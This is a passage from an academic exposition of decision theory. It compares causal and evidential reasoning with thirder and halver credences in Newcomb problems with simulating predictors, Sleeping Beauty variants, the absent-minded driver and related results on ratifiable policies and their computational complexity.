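Your credence that you are the simulated chooser, s, is therefore 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halving. If, as before, the simulated chooser wants the real one to be rich, CDT favours one-boxing when s exceeds k/(M + k). With the usual $1,000 in the small box, this threshold is 1/1001. Both credences exceed it, so CDT favours one-boxing under both rules.

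Suppose, however, that the small box holds $400,000. The threshold rises to 2/7, or about 0.286, which lies between the two credences. Under thirding, one-boxing is better by

1/3 × $1,000,000 - 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667,

and under halving it is worse by

3/4 × $400,000 - 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $50,000.

Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and one of two-boxing is worth $400,000 + $250,000 = $650,000. One-boxing is therefore the better policy, and someone who follows CDT will one-box if they are a thirder but not if they are a halver.

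Thirding agrees with the best policy in general, not just for these numbers. A predictor of this type has accuracy R if it simulates people with probability 2R - 1 and otherwise fills the box at random. Under thirding, s is then (2R - 1)/2R, and CDT favours one-boxing when R exceeds 1/2 + k/(2M). This is the same threshold as for EDT and for the best policy in the standard problem. Under halving, the threshold is (M + 3k)/(2M + 2k), which is always higher. With $400,000 in the small box, a thirder one-boxes if the predictor's accuracy is above 70%, while a halver does so only if it is above about 78.6%.

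A halver's choice also depends on how the predictor comes to make mistakes. Imagine a different predictor that simulates everyone but has a careless assistant, who does the opposite of what the simulation indicates a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is also 75%, and the best policy has the same value as before. But now there are always two choosers, so s is 1/2 under both rules. If you are the simulation, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by only 0.5, so the expected gain from one-boxing is

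1/2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 - 1/2 × $400,000 = $50,000.

The halver now takes one box, while a thirder takes one box in both cases. The halver can defend choosing differently in the two cases, since she is more likely to be a simulation when the predictor simulates everyone. But if she hoped that CDT with the right credences would reproduce the best policy, she has to explain why it does so for only one of these predictors.

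### Why thirding suits CDT

Thirding counts a world twice if you choose twice in it, and a policy also takes effect twice there. Conitzer illustrates this with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which Beauty presses Left or Right each time she wakes. She gets 3 units for pressing Left if the coin landed heads, and 2 units each time she presses Right if it landed tails. Any other press earns nothing.

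A halver values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she presses Left. A thirder values Left at 1/3 × 3 = 1 and Right at 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, so she presses Right. In advance, always pressing Left is worth 1.5 and always pressing Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. The halver gives tails too little weight because she overlooks that she will collect the 2 units twice if the coin lands tails.

Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest expected total in every problem he calls additive. A problem is additive if your acts don't affect how many times you choose or what you know when you do, and each act contributes separately to the total. The 75% predictor case meets these conditions. The simulated chooser adds $1,000,000 by one-boxing, the real one adds the contents of the small box by two-boxing, and neither amount depends on what the other chooser does.

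A weaker but more general result covers the many problems that aren't additive. A policy is ratifiable if, when you expect to follow it everywhere, you would gain nothing, according to CDT, by departing from it on this one occasion. According to Cooper and colleagues, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when everything that depends on your policy is an exact copy of you, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a follower of CDT who uses thirding. Jessica Taylor stated a version of this for updateless decision theory in 2016, and Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out exactly which policies are ratifiable in 2022.

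The idea of the proof is fairly simple. Suppose that everyone who might be you follows some policy, and then all of them change it slightly, so that with a small probability ε they do act a instead of whatever the policy prescribes. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that one of you is in situation s, and let G(s, a) be the gain caused by doing a once in s while everyone else keeps to the policy. The expected value of the policy then changes by about

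ε × Σ N(s) × G(s, a),

summing over all the situations. This leaves out the cases where two of you do a at once, but they have a probability of about ε², which is negligible when ε is small.

Now consider a single chooser who doesn't know which situation she is in. As a thirder, her credence in s is N(s) divided by the total expected number of choosers. Under CDT, her expected gain from doing a is therefore

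Σ N(s) × G(s, a) / Σ N(s).

Apart from a positive factor, this is the same sum. If a policy is already the best, no small change can improve it, so the sum can't be positive for any act, and CDT gives her no reason to depart. (With the 75% predictor, the expected number of choosers is 1.5. Multiplying this by the thirder's gain of $66,667 gives $100,000, the difference between the two policies.)

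### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's own example is a driver on his way home at night. He gets 0 units if he leaves the motorway at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he passes both. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. This problem isn't additive, because if he leaves at the first exit he never reaches the second.

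Since he can't tell the exits apart, his policy consists of one number p, the probability of continuing when he reaches an exit. Its value is

4p(1 - p) + p² = 4p - 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1 and always leaving is worth 0, so he does best by randomising.

Suppose he is at an exit and expects to follow this policy. He reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two journeys out of three, so under thirding his credence is 3/5 that he is at the first and 2/5 that he is at the second. If he leaves now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he will follow the policy at the second, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He has no reason to prefer either act, so the best policy is ratifiable.

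A halving driver would divide the two-thirds chance that he passes the first exit equally between the two exits. His credence that he is at the second would be only 1/3, and continuing would look better than exiting, with an expected value of 5/3 against 4/3. Under halving, the ratifiable policy is to continue with a probability of about 0.743. That policy is worth about 1.316, only slightly less than the best policy, but he can't expect to follow the best policy and still endorse it.

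Halving does better than thirding when combined with EDT. A follower of EDT already counts the other choosers' acts along with her own, so if she also uses thirding, she counts them twice. Suppose the small box holds $600,000. Against the 75% predictor, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $850,000. If she uses thirding, she gives tails a credence of 2/3 and values one-boxing at $833,333 and two-boxing at $766,667, so she one-boxes even though two-boxing is the better policy. If she uses halving, her values match those of the policies exactly.

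For this reason, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs EDT with a form of halving and CDT with thirding. The best policy is consistent with either pair. So a halver doesn't have to give up good policies if she accepts EDT and everyone who might be her sees the same thing.

### Do better winnings make thirding correct?

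Conitzer warns against concluding that thirding must be the right rule for followers of CDT just because it makes them richer. His example is a game he calls Three Awakenings, which has no coin toss. Beauty wakes three times, remembers nothing of the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

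Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on the other two days, but doesn't know which one. Pressing Right now adds $100 to her total either way, raising it from $200 to $300 if the other presses are Left and from nothing to $100 if they are Right. Under CDT she therefore presses Right. Since she reasons the same way each day, she gets $100, when she could have had $200 by pressing Left every time. Nobody disputes her credences here, because she wakes three times whatever happens.

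Conitzer then adds a biased coin that gives her a 99% chance of playing this game and a 1% chance of playing another, in which she gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either game, so her credence that she is playing the first game should be 99%, and she presses Right. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left every time and her average winnings would rise from $99 to $201, but her credence would still be wrong.

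This is a good reason not to infer credences from winnings in general. It is less clear that it undermines the argument from additive problems, since Three Awakenings depends on how one press affects the value of another, which additive problems exclude. Conitzer thinks his result counts somewhat in favour of thirding but doesn't settle the matter. A halver can reject the ex ante standard and reply that once Beauty is awake, she should act on what she now believes, whether or not this agrees with what was best on Sunday. Updateless theorists and their critics have the same disagreement about what "correct" means.

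Three Awakenings also shows that the general theorem doesn't rule out bad policies. If Beauty can randomise independently each day, her best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 0.146, which is worth about $221. This policy is ratifiable, as the theorem requires. But so is always pressing Right, which is worth $100, and so is the worst policy of all, pressing Right with a probability of about 0.854, which is worth about $79. At 0.854, given how she is likely to act on the other two days, both buttons have the same expected value under CDT, so she sees no gain in changing.

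So the best policy is always ratifiable, meaning that a thirder who expects to follow it will be content to do so. But bad policies can be ratifiable too, and if she expects to follow one, CDT may give her no reason to change. An updateless agent instead compares the policies directly and chooses the best.

### Predictors that don't run simulations

The theorem covers predictors whose forecasts depend on you only through exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends to predictors that work in some other way, or to people who merely think alike. They use a dependence function, F(p), the probability that the other party does something if your policy is to do it with probability p. For the 75% predictor, the probability of a full box is F(p) = 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that you one-box.

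Their main example has two bank robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who are in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora first takes a sleeping drug that stops her from forming new memories. She then wakes twice and chooses each time, so she can't remember the first choice when she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
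|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if her own policy is to cooperate with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² - (4/3)p³.

This formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose that on each occasion Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. Working out the chance of each possible vote gives exactly this formula. Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora were running the simulations, whether or not she is.

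On this model there are seven Dorotheas, three in each of Theodora's two decisions and one real one. Under thirding, Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation. If she is, her vote matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 - p), and it then changes the probability that Theodora cooperates by 2/3. This benefits her only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, and the benefit is worth 3 units. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. The expected gain from cooperating is

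(6/7) × 4p(1 - p) × F(p) - (1/7) × 2.

(The 4 comes from 2 × 2/3 × 3.) There are three ratifiable policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Value in advance | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 | |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 | the worst policy |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 | the best policy |

The best policy is ratifiable here too, although Theodora isn't an exact copy. But the worst policy is also ratifiable, as in Three Awakenings, and so is never cooperating, since one vote can't change a unanimous majority.

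The calculation assumes that Dorothea wants the real Dorothea to do well even if she herself is the copy. Similarly, CDT recommended cooperation to the embezzling twins only if they cared about each other. Cooper and colleagues build this assumption into their framework by giving the same goal to everyone the agent might be. They don't argue that a selfish twin would have that goal, so the extension doesn't help with twins who care only about whichever person they turn out to be.

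How generally can someone reason as if there were simulations? A dependence function can come from a fixed number of simulated choices exactly when it is a polynomial that we can write without negative coefficients, using the probabilities of all the acts as variables. Theodora's formula has a negative term, but it disappears if we write the formula in terms of both p and 1 - p:

F(p) = (1/6)(1 - p)³ + (1/2)p(1 - p)² + (5/2)p²(1 - p) + (5/6)p³.

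Some simple functions fail this test. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 - p), so that it is certainly full for someone who tosses a fair coin and certainly empty for someone who never randomises. No fixed number of simulations could produce this function, because a coin-tosser's simulated choices might all come out the same by chance. The predictor would then have to treat her like someone who never randomises and leave the box empty.

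If F is continuous, meaning that small changes in your policy never make it jump, simulations can at least approximate it. The predictor runs many simulations, works out how often they did the act, and applies F to that frequency. With more simulations, the approximation improves, and its best policies get closer to those of the original problem. But this doesn't tell us much about which policies are ratifiable, meaning that a follower of CDT could accept them. If we choose odd enough approximations, with many tiny ripples, we can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones.

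Cooper and colleagues get a stronger result if F is differentiable, which means roughly that its graph has a definite slope at every point. Under CDT, you consider changing only one act, so the simulations need to match F's value and slope only at the policy you expect to follow. If you expected to follow another policy, you would believe in different simulations. With credences of this kind, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

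They also give a version without simulations, in which your credence that you are a particular part of the situation depends on how strongly that part responds to your policy. They apply it to a second pair of twins, Dorothea and Theodora. The real Dorothea chooses under medication that makes her choice random 20% of the time. Theodora cooperates on each of two occasions with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which isn't a polynomial but has a slope at every point. Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora on one of those occasions. Cooperating loses 2 in the first case and gains an average of 0.6 in the second, so it is better by 5/6 × 0.6 - 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. This agrees with the best policy, which is always to cooperate.

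These credences are hard to take at face value. In the same problem, Cooper and colleagues also construct local simulations in which Dorothea has credence 1/3 that she is herself and still cooperates. Infinitely many sets of credences are acceptable, because you can change how probable you think a position is and compensate by changing how much your act matters there. In Sleeping Beauty, thirders and halvers at least disagree about how many times someone woke up and how that should affect her beliefs. Here nothing about the twins determines whether 1/6 or 1/3 is correct. The credences make CDT compatible with the best policy, but a causalist who doubts that she could be her sister has been given no independent reason to adopt them.

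### When no credences work

If a dependence function can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable credences make the best policy ratifiable. In Cooper and colleagues' example, someone has given you a bottle of wine. Yesterday a predictor poisoned it if there was any positive probability that you would drink it. You value drinking good wine at 1, not drinking at 0 and drinking poison at -100. The best policy is never to drink, since any positive probability of drinking means the wine is poisoned.

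Suppose you expect never to drink. The wine in front of you is safe. If you are the real chooser, drinking it this once would gain you 1. If you are part of the prediction, your act makes no difference, because the real chooser won't drink whether or not the bottle is poisoned. So CDT favours drinking as long as you think there is some chance that you are real, which means that never drinking isn't ratifiable.

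This conclusion assumes that you give some credence to being an exact copy of yourself that certainly exists, and none to situations that your policy rules out, such as one in which the wine is already poisoned. Both assumptions are very weak, and a rule that violated either would be strange even apart from this case. A thirder's failure here therefore isn't a reason to prefer halving.

A rule from the discussion of computer programs causes trouble similar to that of the poisoned wine, which may seem contrived. Suppose that the predictor fills the large box if and only if the probability that you will one-box is at least 95%. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of exactly 95%, which is worth M + 0.05k. A randomised policy is ratifiable only if one-boxing and two-boxing look equally good. Your credences might make them look equally good for one value of k, but not if the small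 box held slightly more money, even though the best policy would be the same. Cooper and colleagues require that credences not depend on the payoffs, so no acceptable set of credences works for every amount in the small box.

Some jumps are harmless. Nozick's rule also has a jump, because the box is full for someone who always one-boxes and empty for anyone who randomises at all. But always one-boxing is ratifiable for anyone with a credence above 1/1001 that she is a simulation whose choice decides whether the box is full.

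It also matters whether you and the simulation can randomise independently. In another example from the same paper, you may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates you and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, you find the $3 half the time and gain an average of 50 cents. Tossing a coin in this way is the best policy, and it is ratifiable.

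But suppose your coin always lands the same way as the simulation's. You will then never find the money, so the best policy is to take neither box. If you expect to do that, the predictor has placed the $3 at random. Each box costs $1 but is worth $1.50 on average, so CDT favours taking one. The theorem's proof assumes that one chooser's act can change while the others stay the same and that coincidences are negligible, and both assumptions are false when all the choosers randomise together.

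### Finding the best policy

Even where the theorem holds, someone still has to find the best policy. Computer scientists have studied how hard this is when an agent forgets what it did before, or has copies that don't know what the others are doing. In such problems, a policy's expected value is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to acts, such as 4p - 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that, conversely, any polynomial can arise from such a problem. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the available probabilities.

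That task is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. It stays hard even if the agent makes at most three choices and can't tell them apart. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-complete, even with a fixed margin of error.

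It is easier to find a policy that is merely ratifiable for CDT with thirding. As the proof of the theorem suggests, these are exactly the policies from which no small change has a positive first-order effect on the expected value. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding one to very high precision is complete for CLS, a class of problems that can always be solved by repeated small improvements, though possibly after an enormous number of steps. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a computer can find a rougher answer in a reasonable time. They also found that the corresponding task for EDT with halving belongs to a related class, PLS, when high precision is required.

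The 2026 paper tests several methods on 61 problems, some of which model agents that can't tell whether they are in a test simulation or in real use. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy finished only on very small problems. Methods that look only for ratifiable policies handled much larger ones. The fastest were forms of regret matching, in which the agent gradually shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far. They were often many times faster than gradient descent and found policies that were at least as good. Gradient descent is the usual method, and it moves in whichever direction the value rises most steeply.

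None of these faster methods guarantees a good policy. The same paper gives the example of an absent-minded driver who faces three exits. He gets 10 for leaving at the third, 1 for passing all of them and nothing otherwise. His best policy is to continue with probability 20/27 at each exit, for an expected payoff of about 1.83. But if he expects always to leave, continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he would leave and get nothing. Always leaving is therefore ratifiable, and gradient descent starting there would never move.

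## When copies see different things

The results about thirding rest on the assumption that everyone you might be sees the same thing as you. If your copies see different things, you may be able to tell which copy you are from what you see. So when the boxes are transparent, much depends on what the predictor shows the simulated chooser.

### Twins in different shoes

Suppose now that the embezzler Sue is an exact copy of Alice. Each can let a $1,000,000 payment to the other go through (cooperate) or cancel it and pay herself $1,000 (defect). On the approach that Cooper and colleagues study, Alice can think she might be Sue and still want Alice to have the money. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either woman, CDT recommends cooperating, because its expected gain over defecting is $499,500, the same as for one-boxing against a simulating predictor. Cooperating is also the best policy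 to choose in advance if Sue is sure to do whatever Alice does.

Now suppose Alice wears red shoes and Sue wears blue ones, and both of them know this. The colours don't affect the payoffs, or presumably how either woman thinks about money, but they let Alice look down and see which of the two she is. CDT then recommends that she defect, because cooperating can only cost her $1,000. If Sue still does whatever Alice does, Alice leaves with $1,000 instead of $1 million.

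CDT can miss the best policy when the people you think you might be are not the people whose choices depend on yours. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins who wear differently coloured shoes. They therefore let an agent give some credence to positions in which she would naturally see something other than what she sees now. In their extended version, a policy has a separate entry for each observation, and they apply their credence rule to one entry at a time while holding the others fixed. Every ex ante optimal policy is then still ratifiable, provided small changes to an entry have smooth effects on what everyone does.

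On this view, Alice could look at her red shoes and still think she might be whatever determines Sue's choice. This is plausible if Sue decides by imagining herself in Alice's place, because the imagined Alice would see red shoes too. If Sue merely thinks like Alice, Alice seems to have no clear reason to doubt who she is.

CDT doesn't always give the wrong answer when the women's shoes differ in colour. Suppose both women want Alice to be rich and can base their choices on the colours. The woman in red defects, which adds $1,000 to Alice's winnings, and the woman in blue cooperates, which adds $1,000,000. Alice gets $1,001,000, more than if both had cooperated. This fits Conitzer's theorem about additive problems, which covers cases where a chooser sees different things on different occasions. CDT gave the wrong answer in the earlier case only because we assumed that the two choices stay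 linked even after each woman knows who she is.

### A Dutch book against evidential reasoners

A follower of EDT cooperates whatever the two women are wearing, because her choice is still evidence about Sue's. But treating a choice as evidence about what someone would do if they saw something different can also lead to losses. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives an example. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time, even though together they guarantee a loss.

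In this version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes, she sees the room's colour but knows nothing else about the tosses.

On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land:

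| Monday's room, Tuesday's room | Probability | Sunday bet | Room bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | +22 | -24 | -2 |
| White, black | 1/4 | -20 | +9 and +9 | -2 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | -20 | +9 and +9 | -2 |
| Black, grey | 1/4 | +22 | -24 | -2 |

The Sunday bet gains 1 on average, so she accepts it under either theory. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. This rules out only the last row of the table. She wakes in a white room exactly once in each of the other three rows, so halvers and thirders agree that each of those rows has a probability of 1/3. If she follows CDT, she expects the room bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22. The bet costs 24, so she refuses it.

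A follower of EDT reasons that white and black rooms are alike for betting purposes. If she accepts in a white room, she would almost certainly accept in a black one too, so she gains 9 twice in the rows with one room of each colour. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 - 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts. She does the same in a black room, and she loses 2 overall.

Her mistake is to ignore the row she ruled out when she saw that she was in a white room. Accepting in a black room loses 24 in that row, so she counts the gains from accepting in black rooms but not the losses. Judged on Sunday, a policy of accepting the room bets loses 3 on average.

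This example limits the earlier result that EDT with halving agrees with the best policy. According to Conitzer, Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that followers of EDT who use halving are safe from Dutch books, but her proof assumed that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. In this example, Beauty can tell a black room from a white one, but EDT still counts what she would do in both.

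She could avoid this by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If you saw someone being kind to a person on her left, you would expect her to be kind to people on her right. The evidence doesn't have to be very strong. If accepting in a white room raises by d the probability that she would accept in a black one, her expected gain from accepting is 6d - 2, so she accepts whenever d is greater than 1/3.

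The same losses can occur when no one forgets anything. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. Each reasons about the other as Beauty reasoned about herself, and their account loses 2. He accepts that it is less clear that two people are irrational if they are guaranteed to lose, although these two want exactly the same thing.

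Conitzer doesn't think his argument applies when an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion or a demon's decision. If so, it would not apply to the usual Newcomb predictor. A predictor that simulates you is harder to classify, because its forecast is the decision of another chooser much like you.

### A million that may be simulated

With transparent boxes, a predictor can give the simulated chooser the same view as the real one. Suppose it follows Drescher's rule, under which only the chooser's response to a full box matters. It simulates the chooser looking at a million dollars, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated chooser takes one box. Assume that the simulation is accurate, that the two choosers randomise independently if they randomise at all, and that both want the real one to be rich.

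Seeing a million doesn't prove that the real box is full. The simulated chooser always sees a million, but the real one sees it only if the simulated one took one box. For opaque boxes, Neal assumed that neither your decision nor anything else you know is evidence about whether you are real, but both can be evidence when you see what the box contains.

Suppose you one-box with probability p when you see a million, and always take both boxes when you see that the large one is empty. The expected number of choosers who see a million is 1 + p, because the simulated chooser certainly sees one and the real chooser sees one with probability p. Under thirding, your credence that you are simulated is therefore

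s = 1/(1 + p).

If you are simulated and take one box, the real chooser finds the million and gets M + (1 - p)k on average. If you take both, she finds an empty box and gets k. One-boxing therefore gains M - pk if you are simulated, and costs k if you are real. The expected gain is

(M - pk)/(1 + p) - pk/(1 + p) = (M - 2pk)/(1 + p).

With the usual sums, this gives:

| Probability of one-boxing on a visible million | Credence that you are simulated | Expected gain from one-boxing |
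|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,000 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $666,000 |
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Someone who expects to one-box gains slightly less than the $499,500 they would gain in the opaque case, because a real chooser who can see that the box is empty will take the thousand.

In the last row, you see $1,000,000 and are sure that you would take both boxes on seeing it. The real chooser will then never see the money, so you must be the simulation. Under CDT you should now take one box, because that would win the real chooser $1,000,000. Two-boxing on a full box is therefore not ratifiable.

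These results match the best policy chosen in advance. A policy of one-boxing with probability p on a full box is worth pM + (1 - p²)k. Its derivative with respect to p is M - 2pk, which equals the expected gain above multiplied by 1 + p, the expected number of choosers who see a million. With the usual sums, the derivative is positive for every p, so the best policy is always to one-box on a full box.

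CDT with thirding would still match the best policy if the small box held much more. If it held $600,000, the best policy would be to one-box on a full box with probability 5/6, which is worth about $1,017,000. With this policy, the real chooser would sometimes take both boxes after the simulated one had taken only one. CDT with thirding also recommends 5/6. Under halving, s is 1 - p/2, and CDT would recommend a probability of about 0.88, which is worth slightly less.

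EDT's recommendation also changes, to one-boxing, because the act is again evidence about what the real box contains. If a follower of EDT takes one box, the other chooser almost certainly does too, and the real chooser gets $1,000,000. If she takes both, the real box is almost certainly empty and the real chooser gets $1,000. The gain from one-boxing is $999,000.

The possibility of being simulated also removes a difficulty with perfect predictors. If the chooser were certain that the million was real, taking both boxes would have probability zero and EDT couldn't evaluate it. But a simulated chooser can take both boxes after seeing a million without making any forecast false.

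It also undermines the argument that you should take both boxes because you would do so whatever you saw. Even CDT no longer implies that you should take both boxes if you see a million. The money you see in a transparent box may not exist, just as the friend behind the opaque box in Neal's argument may not.

CDT still favours one-boxing when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose an assistant does the opposite of what the simulation indicates 1% of the time. If someone who expects to take both boxes sees a million dollars, her credence that she is simulated is 100/101. CDT then favours one-boxing by about $970,000. If she expects to one-box, it does so by about $491,000.

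### What the simulation sees

With transparent boxes, the prediction influences the choice, as Neal notes, because you see its result before you choose. The predictor therefore can't simulate your choice without first deciding what the simulated chooser will see. Here are some of the possibilities, assuming accurate simulations:

| What the predictor simulates you seeing | When it fills the real box | Best policy | Winnings |
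|---|---|---|---|
| A full box | The simulation takes one box | One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 |
| An empty box | The simulation takes one box | Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 |
| A closed box | The simulation takes one box | One-box if closed, two-box if full | $1,001,000 |
| A full box and an empty box, separately | Both simulations take one box | Always one-box | $1,000,000 |

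If the simulated chooser sees only an empty or a closed box, then anyone who sees a million knows that she is real. CDT and EDT both recommend that she take both boxes, and doing so is also part of the best policy. The predictor never simulated what she would do on seeing a million, so her willingness to take the thousand as well did not make the large box less likely to be full.

If the predictor only simulates the chooser seeing an empty box, the best policy is to take just that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. The simulated chooser sees an empty box and takes only that one, so the predictor fills the real box, and the real chooser takes both. Under Drescher's rule, this policy is the worst one.

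The last row of the table is a way of carrying out the strict rule. Two of the three choosers are simulated, so before you look, your credence that you are simulated should be 2/3. This figure should change after you look, because only one of the simulated choosers sees a full box. If you always one-box, the real chooser also sees a full box, so your credence that you are simulated should be 1/2 if you see a million and 1 if you see an empty box.

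The possibility that you are a simulation makes it less odd to take only an empty box and leave the $1,000. If you always one-box and the simulations are accurate, the only chooser who sees an empty box is simulated. If you are that chooser, you can cause the predictor to fill the real box by taking only the empty one. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by $1,000,000 when you see an empty box and by $499,500 when you see a full one.

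Always two-boxing is also ratifiable here. If you expect to two-box whatever you see, you can infer from a full box that you are simulated, but one-boxing would achieve nothing because the other simulated chooser will take both boxes. On seeing an empty box, one-boxing loses an average of $500. To abandon this policy, you would have to consider changing both responses together. But the bad policy is fragile, because CDT recommends one-boxing on seeing an empty box if you think there is even slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that you would one-box on seeing a full one.

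A follower of EDT can escape more easily if she thinks her response to a full box is evidence about her response to an empty one. Beauty lost money by relying on this kind of evidence in the coloured rooms, but here it leads to the better policy.

A predictor can also use simulations to follow the actual-choice rule, under which the forecast must match what you really do. It tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you with a full box or an empty one. If your simulated choice matches those contents, it sets up the real box the same way. Otherwise it simulates you with the other contents and applies the same test. If neither simulation gives a match, it leaves the real box empty.

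Someone who matches the box's contents, taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty, gets whichever result the coin toss determines, for an average of $500,500. Someone who always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. A matcher who follows CDT with thirding will switch to always one-boxing, because when she sees an empty box she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and she expects to gain $499,000 by taking one box. Someone who always one-boxes should have a credence of 3/5 that she is simulated before she looks, and 1/2 after she sees the million.

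Finally, the simulated scene might differ from the real one in a way the chooser can detect. As with the flaws in a simulated room, a chooser who knows which scene is real can take one box in the simulation and both in reality. Knowing only that the scenes differ isn't enough. If one room has green walls and the other has blue, and you have no idea which is real, seeing green walls doesn't change your credence that you are simulated.

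A weak clue isn't enough to return CDT to two-boxing either. Under Drescher's rule, someone who expects to one-box on a full box gains sM - k by doing so. CDT therefore returns to two-boxing only if s is below 1/1000, which means she must be more than 99.9% sure that the million is real.

If the choosers are computer programs, small differences in what they see might also affect how many choosers there are. Two identical runs of a program might be only one conscious being, and Neal asks whether a barely perceptible difference in colour would then make them two. The argument for one-boxing needs two choosers, so a slight difference might help it, but if they could recognise the difference, each would know which one she was.

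### Has the problem changed?

One objection is that this is no longer the transparent-box problem. In the original story, you see a million in the box, but in the argument above, we know only that either you or a simulation of you sees one. Two-boxers can agree that a simulated chooser might have a reason to take one box, because their claim was about someone who has real money in front of her.

If we take the story literally and suppose that she knows the money is real, then s is zero, and CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes as long as the predictor can make mistakes. If it can't, seeing a million means that she will one-box, so she has nothing left to decide. With a perfect predictor, we therefore have to say where someone might see a million and take both boxes. This could happen in a simulation or in a hypothetical situation that the predictor has reasoned about.

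A defender of the simulation argument can also ask how the chooser knows that she is real. The reader knows from the story, but the chooser has to rely on what she can see and remember, and an accurate simulation would have the same evidence. If the story gave her a sign that the simulation lacked, the predictor would have simulated her response to a scene without the sign, and its forecast wouldn't cover what she does when she sees it.

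Two-boxers might reply that the choosers do have different evidence, even if neither can tell which she is, because one sees money and the other only seems to. On this view, a real chooser who sees the million knows it is there and should take the thousand as well. But the simulated chooser would reason the same way and take both boxes, so the real chooser would hardly ever see a million.

A stronger reply is that the predictor may not need a simulation that could be you. The simulation only has to produce the same choices as you. It could be a bare calculation, or even an agent with the opposite aims that always acts against them, and you would have little reason to think you might be either. Many cases lie between a bare calculation and an atom-for-atom replica, and there may be no sharp point at which a simulation becomes a candidate for being you. But CDT doesn't need a sharp line to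 recommend one-boxing, since a credence just over 1 in 1,000 that you are the simulation is enough.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that CDT recommends one-boxing whenever the boxes are transparent. CDT recommends it only to a chooser who can't rule out that she is simulated and who would care about the real chooser if she were. If she has enough evidence to rule out being simulated, CDT recommends two-boxing, as usual.

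### The updateless answer

An updateless agent doesn't need to ask whether she is real, because she follows the policy that is best given what the predictor simulates. If it simulates only one scene, she and a CDT follower make the same choice when they see a million.

She also changes both responses together when the predictor simulates both contents, so she can't get stuck always two-boxing. And she refuses Conitzer's room bets, even if she is sure she would treat white and black rooms alike. When she wakes in a white room, she still counts the case of a black room followed by a grey one, where her policy would have lost 24.

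She needs a view about how her response to one observation is connected to what other people do, rather than about which copy she is. The coloured shoes show why this can be difficult. Suppose each embezzler wants money only for herself, and they follow the same policy, which can depend on shoe colour. Before an embezzler knows which shoes she will wear, cooperating in both colours is worth $1,000,000 to her. Defecting in red and cooperating in blue is worth only $500,500, because she is equally likely to get $1,001,000 or nothing.

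But suppose Alice has always known that she would wear red shoes, and chooses only the instruction for red. She should cooperate if Sue copies whatever Alice does, but defect if Sue follows a separate instruction for blue shoes that Alice's choice doesn't affect.
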